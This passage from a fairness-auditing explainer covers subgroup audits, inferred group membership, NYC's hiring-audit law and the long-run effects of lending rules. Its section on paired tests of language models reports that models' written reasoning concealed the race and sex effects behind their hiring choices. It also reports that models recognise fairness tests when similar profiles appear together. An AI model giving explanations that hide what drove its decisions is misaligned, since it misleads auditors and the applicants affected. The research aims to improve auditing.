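| A | 60% | 30% | 45% |
| B | 30% | 60% | 45% |
| Everyone | 45% | 45% | 45% |

The lender satisfies demographic parity for group and for sex, yet men in B are half as likely to get a loan as men in A. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, call this problem fairness gerrymandering, after the practice of drawing electoral districts to favour a party. In their most extreme example, a rule selects every Black man and every white woman and nobody else, which is half of each race and half of each sex. The researchers found similar, less extreme violations when they applied standard machine-learning methods to real data.

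An auditor who tests every combination of ten yes-or-no characteristics has 1,024 groups to examine, and each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm. If an auditor makes 20 independent comparisons at the 95% confidence level and no real gap exists, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%.

A simple correction divides the permitted 5% error rate by the number of tests. For 20 tests, this replaces 1.96 in the formula with 3.02, so the margin for 100 repayers from each group grows from 13 points to 21. Subgroups also contain fewer people, which widens the margin further. With 25 repayers from each, the corrected margin is about 41 points, so the auditor would miss most gaps that matter.

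As with multicalibration, the amount of data needed grows much more slowly than the number of subgroups, as long as the auditor looks for gaps only in reasonably large subgroups. Kearns and colleagues therefore multiply a subgroup's gap by its share of the population and limit the result. If the limit is 0.01, the selection rate of a subgroup with 20% of the population can differ from the overall rate by at most 5 percentage points. A subgroup with 1% of the population gets no protection, since even a gap of 100 percentage points is within the limit.

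Searching all the subgroups poses the same computational problem as multicalibration, but ordinary learning software often works well enough in practice. The auditor trains a model to predict the system's decisions from protected characteristics alone, then checks the subgroup for which the model predicts unusually few approvals. Researchers have used this approach to find and reduce gaps in false positive rates across subgroups defined by 18 characteristics in data on communities and crime.

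A sensible auditor would choose a few combinations of attributes in advance, such as race with sex, and use software to search for others. Because a search picks out the largest gaps, including those caused by chance, the auditor should check any gap it finds against records left out of the search.

### When nobody recorded the group

All of this requires knowing each person's group. US lenders generally may not ask applicants for their race except for home loans, so auditors often estimate it from surname and address. Suppose 60% of people with an applicant's surname belong to B, and the applicant lives in the south of a city, where 90% of B and 10% of A live. If surname and address are otherwise unrelated, the chance that the applicant belongs to B is

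(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 93%.

*Equalized odds postprocessing under imperfect group information* (Awasthi, Kleindessner and Morgenstern, 2019) explains that random mistakes in these estimates make a system look fairer than it is. If an auditor randomly assigned 20% of each group to the wrong group, our lender's selection rates would appear to be 40% and 25%, a gap of 15 points instead of 25. The gap in true positive rates would appear to be 13 points instead of 22.5.

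Mistakes in guessing people's group from their address aren't random, though, and can exaggerate a gap. In the earlier example, the lender that knew only where its applicants lived approved 90% of A and 10% of B. An auditor who assumed that everyone in the north belonged to A and everyone in the south to B would find selection rates of 100% and 0%.

The same distinction matters when a developer uses estimated groups to correct a system. Awasthi and colleagues studied the method that Hardt and colleagues proposed for equalized odds. They assumed that the developer chooses the adjustment using faulty group records but knows each new applicant's true group. They prove that the adjustment can't widen the gap between groups in either error rate if two conditions hold. The first is that, among people of the same group and outcome, mistakes in the group records are unrelated to the original decisions.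 The second is that the groups' rates of these mistakes add up to no more than 100%. They think the first condition is plausible when a developer predicts race from surname and creditworthiness from income. If address affects both predictions, the condition will often fail, and the adjustment may make the system less fair.

Applicants could instead provide the information themselves without revealing it to the employer. *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data* (2026) surveys people about a system that would store their answers in several places and calculate group statistics without exposing anyone's answer. This avoids guessing, but the people who volunteer may differ from those who don't.

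The EU limits the holding of data about ethnicity, religion and health, but these limits don't cover sex or age. Its AI Act makes an exception to them for detecting and correcting bias, but only if other data, including synthetic or anonymous data, wouldn't be enough. The developer must restrict access to the data and delete it after correcting the bias. The exception originally covered developers of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring and credit scoring. A 2026 amendment extended it to other AI systems and to the organizations that use them.

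The US is moving towards collecting less official data. Since 1966, employers have had to file workforce reports, which the EEOC voted to end in December 2026. The reports covered employees but not applicants, so nobody could use them to calculate selection rates. Karla Gilbride, the agency's former general counsel, told NPR's *Trump's EEOC overturns 1966 rule requiring companies to report workers' race* (2026) that the reports helped investigators quickly decide which employers to focus on. The EEOC's chair, Andrea Lucas, says the agency can still subpoena such data during an investigation. But a subpoena at that stage won't help investigators decide where to begin, and it produces nothing if the employer didn't keep records.

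### Paired tests of language models

An employer that asks a language model whom to interview often has no outcome data, at least for the people it rejects. Auditors can instead use a paired test, the same idea as sending employers identical applications under different names. They give the model the same résumé twice, changing only the name or stated group, and count how often its answer changes.

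Changing only the name on a résumé tests for equal treatment. Both versions have the same qualifications, so the auditor doesn't need to know who would do the job well or whether base rates differ. Pairing also makes the estimate more precise. Suppose a model changes its recommendation on 60 of 1,000 résumés, 50 times in favour of the first name and 10 times in favour of the second. The gap is 4 percentage points, with a margin of error of 1.5 points. If the auditor had used a separate set of 1,000 résumés for each name and the model had recommended about half of them, the margin would be 4.4 points and the same gap could be due to chance.

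Early paired tests suggested that telling the model to ignore race and sex was an easy fix for the problem. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested this under more realistic conditions. They took real résumés from the information-technology sector, varied the names to suggest Black or white and male or female candidates, and asked models whether to interview each one. They tried four anti-bias instructions and averaged the results.

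The researchers first tested four open models with a simple prompt, and the racial gap in interview rates was below 2 percentage points in all of them. They then added a company's name, location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With details from Meta, the gap in one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 points to 11. In three leading commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash), it was 6 to 9 points. Asking the commercial models to explain their reasoning before answering removed the gap, but it returned when the prompt also said to accept only the top 10% of candidates.

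Where there were gaps, the models favoured Black candidates over white ones and women over men. Deleting the statements about diversity from Meta's description made little difference to the gaps, though such statements by companies had seemed a likely cause.

The models' written reasoning did not reveal the bias either. Karvonen and Marks looked at 63 résumés for which Claude 4 Sonnet changed its decision when the candidate's apparent race or sex changed. The reasoning did not mention race or sex in any of these cases. An auditor who reads only the explanations could therefore miss a 10-point gap.

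Removing names didn't stop the models from treating groups differently. When the researchers added membership of an alumni group to anonymous résumés, the models favoured people from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black institutions, over people from Georgetown and Emory. A college can also suggest prestige or a region, so this result alone doesn't prove that the models were responding to race.

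The most effective remedy changed the model's internal calculations. The researchers measured how the model's internal activity differed, on average, between texts about Black and white people and between texts about men and women. They then moved its activity to the midpoint of each difference whenever it read a résumé. This reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points, and usually below 1. It also reduced the effect of the college names, which is better evidence that race was involved. It lowered the model's score on a general knowledge test by 0.1 to 3.7 points. An employer can do this only with a model whose internals it can access.

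These models are now one or more generations old, so the sizes of their gaps are weak evidence about current models. The prompts also left out detailed job descriptions. Karvonen and Marks cite a larger study by An and colleagues that included them and found gaps of only 1 to 2 points. Auditors of newer models should still use the employer's actual prompt, because a small change in wording can create or remove a gap.

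### What paired tests can miss

A model may recognize that it is being given a paired test. *The Audit Decides the Verdict* (2026) showed models sets of profiles and asked what the task was for. The models described 89% of the sets as tests of fairness or bias when the profiles openly differed by group, compared with 2% when the researchers disguised the comparison. But they gave the same answer for 89% of the sets whose profiles differed only in an irrelevant detail, so they were probably reacting to seeing near-identical profiles together. When shown only one profile, they never described the task as a fairness test. Auditors should therefore show models one résumé at a time, as Karvonen and Marks did.

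A model can also pass because it judges candidates badly. If it recommended people at random, it would treat every name alike on average. *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025) warns that auditors often assume a tool is competent and mistake this failure for fairness. An auditor can check for this by including some résumés that plainly don't fit the job.

A competent model that ignores names can still select groups at very different rates, because real applicants differ in more than their names. In *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026) studied the actual results of 4 million applications from 3 million people, all screened by one vendor's algorithms. They checked each position for adverse impact under US employment standards. About 26% of applications from Black people went to positions where the algorithm had an adverse impact on Black applicants. The corresponding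 figure for Asian people was about 15%.

This is consistent with the paired tests in which language models favoured Black candidates, because the studies tested different tools and measured different things. A paired test holds qualifications fixed, while selection rates also reflect differences in schooling, experience and anything else the algorithm considers. An employer needs both results to tell whether a gap comes from the effect of group membership on the model's output or from the other features it scores highly.

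Bommasani and colleagues also found that, among people who applied to ten positions, the algorithms recommended rejecting 4% from all ten, more than chance would explain. An audit of one employer would miss this pattern. If many employers use the same vendor, one tool's mistakes can shut a person out of much of the job market.

### Parity on paper and discrimination in practice

Paired applications can also show whether an ordinary fairness audit is reliable. *The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2026) used an earlier experiment in which researchers sent 40,208 invented résumés to 13,371 job openings in 11 US cities. The résumés were comparable except for the applicant's age. Employers called back 19% of applicants aged about 30, but 14% of those aged about 50 or 65.

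Sariola and colleagues trained two kinds of model to predict callbacks, as an employer might to automate its past decisions. They also applied a common correction, deleting from the training data older applicants who got no callback, until both age groups had the same callback rate. They then measured the gap between the age groups' false positive rates. The false positive rate here is the share of applicants with no callback on record for whom the model predicted one.

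The recorded callbacks were discriminatory, so they made a poor standard for judging the models. Because the résumés were comparable by design, the researchers could assume that fair employers would have called back both age groups equally often. They estimated how much age had affected each applicant's chances of a callback. They then removed callbacks from younger applicants and gave them to older ones until the rates matched, starting with the cases where age had probably mattered most.

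| Model and training data | Standard used in the test | Gap in false positive rates |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest, older applicants deleted | Recorded callbacks | 3.1 points in favour of older applicants |
| Random forest, older applicants deleted | Corrected callbacks | 4.2 points against older applicants |
| Neural network, older applicants deleted | Corrected callbacks | 9.5 points against older applicants |
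| Random forest, callbacks corrected | Corrected callbacks | 1.7 points against older applicants |

The first two rows describe the same model. It discriminated against older people, but seemed to favour them slightly when judged by the employers' own decisions. When the researchers doubled the discrimination in the data, the model seemed to favour older applicants by 3.8 points on that measure, but the actual difference was 13.3 points against them.

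The exact figures are uncertain. The models predicted callbacks poorly, ranking a successful applicant above an unsuccessful one less than 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The corrected callbacks depend on estimates of whose age mattered, and they can't be checked against job performance because the applicants were invented. Still, the change of direction is a good reason not to accept an audit that treats past hiring decisions as correct. Few employers could run an experiment with 40,000 résumés, but an employer could have its recruiters review a few hundred pairs.

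### New York City's bias-audit law

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, was one of the first laws to require audits of hiring software. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year, publish a summary of the audit and notify applicants. The auditor calculates selection rates by sex, race and combinations of the two, and divides each group's rate by the highest group's rate. For tools that give scores, the auditor instead compares the share of each group that scores above the median.

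Few employers have published audits. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) describes a search that took hundreds of hours and found 116 audits in 44 reports, covering about 2% of Fortune 500 companies. An industry report found that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants. Some of that software may fall outside the law, which covers a tool only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule people. Employers decide for themselves whether their tools meet these conditions, so outsiders can't tell whether an employer without an audit is breaking the law. *Null Compliance* (2024) uses its title as the name for this situation.

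Existing audits are hard to rely on. An auditor may combine data from many employers, so a company can publish an audit that includes none of its own applicants. About 16% of the reports used "test data" instead of real applications, and at least one audit used scores from a random number generator. The median is also a poor substitute for an employer's actual cut-off. If 51% of men and 49% of women score above the median, the published ratio is 0.96. If the employer then interviews only the highest scorers, 10% of the men and 5% of the women, the real ratio is 0.5.

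Missing data is the most common problem. In 83% of the audits, some applicants had no recorded race or sex, and in some audits most applicants didn't. Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much this could change a group's selection rate. Suppose a tool selects 50 of 100 known members of a group, and another 40 applicants have no recorded group. If all 40 belonged to this group, its selection rate could be anywhere from 36% (50 of 140) to 64% (90 of 140), depending on how many of them were selected.

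Of the audits as published, 53% had at least one ratio below 0.8, the four-fifths threshold. After allowing for missing data in this way, 70% of the individual ratios could be below 0.8. That is a worst case, since the missing applicants are unlikely to all belong to one group. If they were distributed like the known applicants, 28% of the ratios would be below 0.8.

The city has done little to check the audits. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarizes a review that the New York State Comptroller published in December 2025. The Comptroller's staff found at least 17 problems in 32 companies' published audits, where the city's consumer and worker protection department had found one. When the Comptroller's staff called the city's helpline to ask about hiring tools, 75% of the calls never reached the department.

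Enforcement may improve. The department accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations and can seek penalties of up to $1,500 per violation per day. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), it also has a new commissioner, more staff and a research division for data-heavy investigations.

Stricter enforcement would produce more audits but wouldn't fix the audit rules. The law leaves out age and disability, two of the grounds in the Workday lawsuit. It takes its racial categories from the workforce reports that the EEOC has voted to end, so the city may have to write its own categories. And because the law requires only selection rates, an audit can't show whether a tool rejects people who would have done the job well more often in one group than in another.

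Gerchick and colleagues recommend a public archive of all audits, a standard format and tests for more groups. These changes would cost little compared with the audits themselves. The city could also require employers to publish results for their own applicants at the cut-off they actually use, with a range that allows for sampling error and missing data. Some small employers would then have to publish an inconclusive result, which would be more useful to applicants than a precise ratio calculated from other companies' data.

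## Following the effects of decisions over time

Audits and fairness criteria each describe a single round of decisions, but decisions change people's later prospects. Repaying a loan makes the next one easier to get, and defaulting makes it harder. Decisions also affect which data a developer has for training the next model. A rule that meets a criterion this year can therefore leave a group better or worse off next year.

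### What a loan does to the next credit score

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, ask whether fairness criteria help the groups they are meant to protect. In their simulations, repaying a loan raises a borrower's credit score by 75 points and defaulting lowers it by 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. These are assumptions, not measurements. A borrower who repays with probability p can then expect a change of

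75p − 150(1 − p) = 225p − 150,

which is positive only if p is above 67%. Applicants whom the lender refuses keep their old scores.

For our lender, a top-band loan raises the borrower's score by 52.5 points on average. A middle-band loan lowers it by 37.5, and a bottom-band loan by 127.5. The change in each group's average score is the group's total change divided by its 1,000 people.

| Rule | Approved in B | Change in B's average | Change in A's average |
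|---|---|---|---|
| One threshold | 200 | +10.5 | +23.6 |
| Equal opportunity, reached by raising B's approvals | 380 | +3.75 | +23.6 |
| Equal selection rates, reached the same way | 450 | +1.1 | +23.6 |
| One threshold for A, but all of B's top and middle bands | 550 | −2.6 | +23.6 |

At 480 approvals, B's average would not change. A fairness criterion can therefore raise a group's average, lower it or leave it unchanged, depending on how many risky loans it leads the lender to make. The gap between the groups' averages grows under all four rules, and it grows faster when the lender makes more middle-band loans in B.

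Liu and colleagues prove that a lender that only maximizes profit never lowers a group's average score, as long as the lender needs a higher chance of repayment to expect a profit than borrowers need to expect a rise in their score. Our lender needs 75% and borrowers need 67%. With a finer score, some applicants would fall between those two figures. A criterion that led the lender to approve them, and nobody riskier, would raise B's average score.

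The researchers also simulated lending to Black and white borrowers, using the 2003 credit scores that Hardt and colleagues had studied. When a default cost the bank four times what it earned on a repaid loan, equal selection rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers, while equal opportunity did not. When the loss was ten times the profit, the bank lent so cautiously that neither criterion lowered the average.

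Errors in the record strengthen the case for both criteria. Suppose again that the credit bureau misses a quarter of B's repayers, all of them in the middle band. Equal selection rates would then raise B's average by about 22.6 points instead of 1.1, provided the bureau recorded repayments on the new loans.

### What the average score leaves out

A credit score doesn't include the loan's value to the borrower. A car loan may let someone take a better job, and someone the lender refuses may turn to a more expensive lender. Some people could gain from a loan even if their score fell, so the 67% figure doesn't reliably indicate who benefits.

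B's average score also doesn't show how individual borrowers fare. Of the 250 extra borrowers in B under equal selection rates, 125 repay and 125 default. Suppose repaying moves a middle-band borrower into the top band and defaulting moves them into the bottom one. The average barely changes, but 125 more people qualify for a loan under the single threshold, while another 125 have much worse prospects.

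Refusing loans can also harm applicants. *FairSense* (2025) describes a lending system in which rejected applicants apply elsewhere, and the extra credit checks lower their scores further. The system satisfies demographic parity at first but can become unfair as the groups' scores drift apart. Developers can't easily predict how the approval threshold and the credit-scoring rules will interact, so *FairSense* proposes simulating such feedback loops before launch.

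Lending more to a disadvantaged group may eventually benefit the lender too. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, simulated 500,000 applicants using the 2003 scores. They assumed that a refusal lowers a score by 50 points, and that a default costs the lender five times what a repaid loan earns. In the first round of lending, the most profitable threshold for Black applicants was about 655. But the lender made the most profit in the second round, after people's scores had changed, if it had used a threshold of about 580 for Black applicants in the first and left the threshold for white applicants unchanged. That second-round profit doesn't include what the lender lost on the riskier loans in the first round.

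Those early losses can be large. Our lender loses an average of 1 on each middle-band loan. If the half of borrowers who repay move into the top band, each will bring in 0.6 on their next loan, or 0.3 for each original loan. The lender would have to lend to each repayer four more times to recover its loss.

The result also depends on how the lender pursues fairness. When Valdrighi and colleagues had the lender narrow the gap in rejection rates instead of lowering the worse-off group's rejection rate, it also rejected more white applicants. In that case, the lender did best in the second round by ignoring fairness.

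### Expectations that confirm themselves

Decisions can also affect people before they apply, because whether they study or train depends partly on how they expect to be treated. *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?* (Coate and Loury, 1993) shows how employers' low expectations of one group can become correct even when the groups start out identical.

In their model, employers choose whom to promote but can't see who has the necessary training. They know only each worker's group and test result. A worker trains if the cost is less than the value of the better job multiplied by how much training raises the chance of getting it.

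Suppose half of trained workers pass the test and the other half get an unclear result. Among untrained workers, 20% get an unclear result and the rest fail. The better job is worth 1 to a worker, and workers' training costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1. An employer gains 3 by promoting a trained worker and loses 10 by promoting an untrained one.

Employers expect most workers in group A to be trained, so they promote even those with unclear test results. Training therefore raises a worker's chance of promotion from 20% to 100%, and the 80% of workers whose training costs are below 0.8 train. Employers expect less of group B and promote only those who pass. Training raises their chance from zero to 50%, so only half of them train. Employers' expectations are correct for both groups, and no single employer can change this pattern, because workers don't know in advance which employer they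 will meet.

Suppose the government requires equal promotion rates, and 90% of workers are in A. The cheapest way for employers to comply is to leave A's standard alone and promote some workers in B who fail the test. At first they have to promote 60% of those who fail. An untrained worker in B then has a 68% chance of promotion, so training adds only 32 points, and fewer people train. Employers then have to promote a larger share of those who fail, and training keeps falling until only 20% of B trains.

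| | A | B before the policy | B after workers adjust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Promoted | 84% | 25% | 84% |

If the government ended the policy, employers would go back to requiring a pass from workers in B.

The same policy can also end the cycle. Suppose the better job is worth only 0.6 to workers, and employers gain 6 by promoting a trained one. In A, 48% of workers train and employers promote 58%. In B, 30% train before the policy. Employers can match A's promotion rate by promoting about a quarter of the workers in B who fail, so training is still worthwhile for more people than before. The trained share in B rises to 48%, and the government can then drop the requirement without any loss to B.

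Coate and Loury suggest that equal promotion rates tend to remove false expectations either when the test is a poor guide to who has trained, or when training wouldn't be worthwhile for the average worker even with the strongest incentives. They think rewarding workers directly for advancing would be more reliable, since it doesn't require employers to lower their standards.

Experiments support parts of this account. In *Statistical Discrimination and Affirmative Action in the Lab*, Dianat, Echenique and Yariv gave participants acting as firms a subsidy for hiring from a group that faced discrimination. The subsidies almost eliminated discrimination, but it returned to its original level after they ended. The effects lasted somewhat longer only when the subsidies had run for a long time.

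Cotton, Hickman and Price (2022), in *Affirmative action and human capital investment*, tested how preferential treatment affects effort by paying students according to their relative performance on a mathematics exam and tracking how much they studied. Preferential treatment increased effort and exam performance for most of the disadvantaged students it targeted, but the most able of them did worse. So the fear that preferences generally discourage effort seems too simple. But the experiment didn't test a fairness criterion in a working algorithm, and exam prizes differ greatly from the rewards of a career.

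### When people respond to the rule

The proofs that equal error rates conflict with equal precision take base rates as fixed. Penn and Patty (2026), in *Revisiting Fairness Impossibility with Endogenous Behavior*, instead let people choose the behaviour that the system tries to detect, such as complying with tax rules. In their model, a person complies if the cost of doing so is no more than

reward × (true positive rate − false positive rate),

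where the reward is what a favourable decision is worth to that person. If the two rates are equal, complying doesn't improve anyone's chances, so the system gives people no reason to comply.

Suppose a tax office exempts from audit 70% of the people who comply and 20% of those who don't, in both groups. The cost of complying follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, averaging 0 in group A and 1 in group B. (A negative cost means that someone would rather comply anyway.) If an exemption is worth 2 to everyone, the expected gain from complying is 0.5 × 2 = 1, so people comply when their cost is below 1, which is 84% of A and 50% of B. Precision, the share of exempted people who comply, is then 95% in A and 78% in B.

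If the tax office made an exemption worth 4 in B, 84% of B would comply as well. The two groups would have the same base rate, and therefore equal error rates and precision. But the same decision would be worth twice as much in B as in A.

Penn and Patty prove that giving the two groups different rewards can always reconcile the two criteria in this model. Different rewards are necessary if compliance costs are higher throughout one group, as in this example. When the cost distributions cross, a single reward may be enough. In one of the paper's examples, a single reward brings compliance to 84% in both groups. In another, the only single "reward" that works is a penalty for complying, a new form of levelling down that cuts compliance to 16% in both groups.

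The result is purely mathematical, and it applies only where people can still change their behaviour, which excludes a criminal record or a diagnosis, for example. A US lender couldn't lawfully give borrowers of one race better terms than those of another. But institutions often vary the consequences of a decision by people's circumstances, as with fines that rise with income.

### Feedback through the data

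Decisions can also change the data without changing anyone's behaviour. Suppose two districts each have 100 crimes a month, and each patrol records 5% of the crimes in its district. Past records wrongly show more crime in the first district, so the police send six patrols there and four to the second. They record 30 crimes in the first district and 20 in the second, which seems to confirm the past records.

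If the police keep assigning patrols in proportion to recorded crime, the false difference will never disappear. If they instead concentrate on the apparent hot spot, sending eight patrols there and two to the other district, they will record 40 crimes in the hot spot and 10 in the other district. Liu and colleagues cite a model by Ensign and others of this kind of loop in predictive policing. Baumann cites an investigation which found that PredPol, a predictive policing system, disproportionately targeted Black and Latino neighbourhoods and largely avoided white ones. A feedback loop could have produced that pattern, but so could the original data alone.

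In this simple example, the police could find the error by dividing recorded crimes by patrols, which gives five per patrol in both districts. In practice, a survey of victims would be a more independent check. Retraining the model more often on police records would repeat the error.

### What to monitor after launch

A developer can't assume that a system will behave after launch as it did in testing. In Amsterdam's welfare pilot, the direction of the bias had reversed by the time the city used the model on real applications. For our lender, a sensible monitoring plan would record five things for each group:

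- how many people apply, and how many are in each score band
- selection rates, including any cases where staff overrule the system
- repayment within each band
- the later credit scores of both borrowers and refused applicants
- the share of outcomes that are missing or that bank statements contradict

The lender should decide in advance how large a change would require action. It expects 20 defaults among 200 top-band loans in B. Chance alone could easily produce 28, but 35 would be a good reason to investigate. Defaults can take a year or more to appear, so the lender should also watch for missed early payments.

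Looking at these figures together helps to identify the cause of a change.

| What the lender finds in B | Likely cause | First response |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer approvals, but the same repayment within each band | A different mix of applicants | Find out who has stopped applying, or why scores have fallen |
| Lower repayment within a band, in B only | The score now overstates repayment in B | Find better features or retrain the model |
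| More recorded defaults, which bank statements contradict | Unequal recording | Correct the record before retraining |
| Accurate predictions, but borrowers' later scores are falling | The loans are harming borrowers | Change the terms or stop making these loans |

A lender's decisions can become more accurate because its earlier loans harmed borrowers. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which loans could only lower people's scores. The lender's accuracy improved after it lent more to Black applicants, because many defaulted and it could then correctly refuse them. Our lender is right about only half the middle-band applicants it refuses, but about 90% of those in the bottom band. So when a default moves someone from the middle band to the bottom, the lender's next round of decisions looks more accurate.

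### When to change something other than the algorithm

If the record is reliable and the score is accurate in both groups, a remaining gap reflects a real difference in people's chances of repaying. Moving the threshold changes who gets a loan but doesn't make the loan easier to repay. In that case, the lender should consider different terms or help for applicants.

Suppose smaller monthly payments raised repayment in the middle band from 50% to 70%. A middle-band loan would then raise the borrower's score by 7.5 points on average instead of lowering it by 37.5. If the lender's gain on a repaid loan and loss on a default stayed the same, its average loss per middle-band loan would fall from 1 to 0.2. It could offer these terms to everyone in the middle band, regardless of group, at a total cost of 140. B's average score would rise by 13.1 points, more than under any rule in the first table.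 The gap in selection rates would still be 25 points, so an auditor who looked only at demographic parity would see no improvement.

The 70% is invented, and a lender would have to test whether new terms work that well. It could offer them to a random half of eligible applicants and compare the two halves' repayment and credit scores after a year or two. The test would also provide real figures to replace the assumed 75 and 150 points.

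Predictions can also help an organization decide whom to assist. Baumann worked with the human services department of Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, on a system for contacting people proactively to distribute rental assistance more effectively. Similarly, a lender could offer budgeting help or a payment plan to people with low scores before they fall behind.

Lenders probably cannot close the whole gap. If childhood surroundings matter as much as the American evidence suggests, help that begins with a loan application will come too late for many people.
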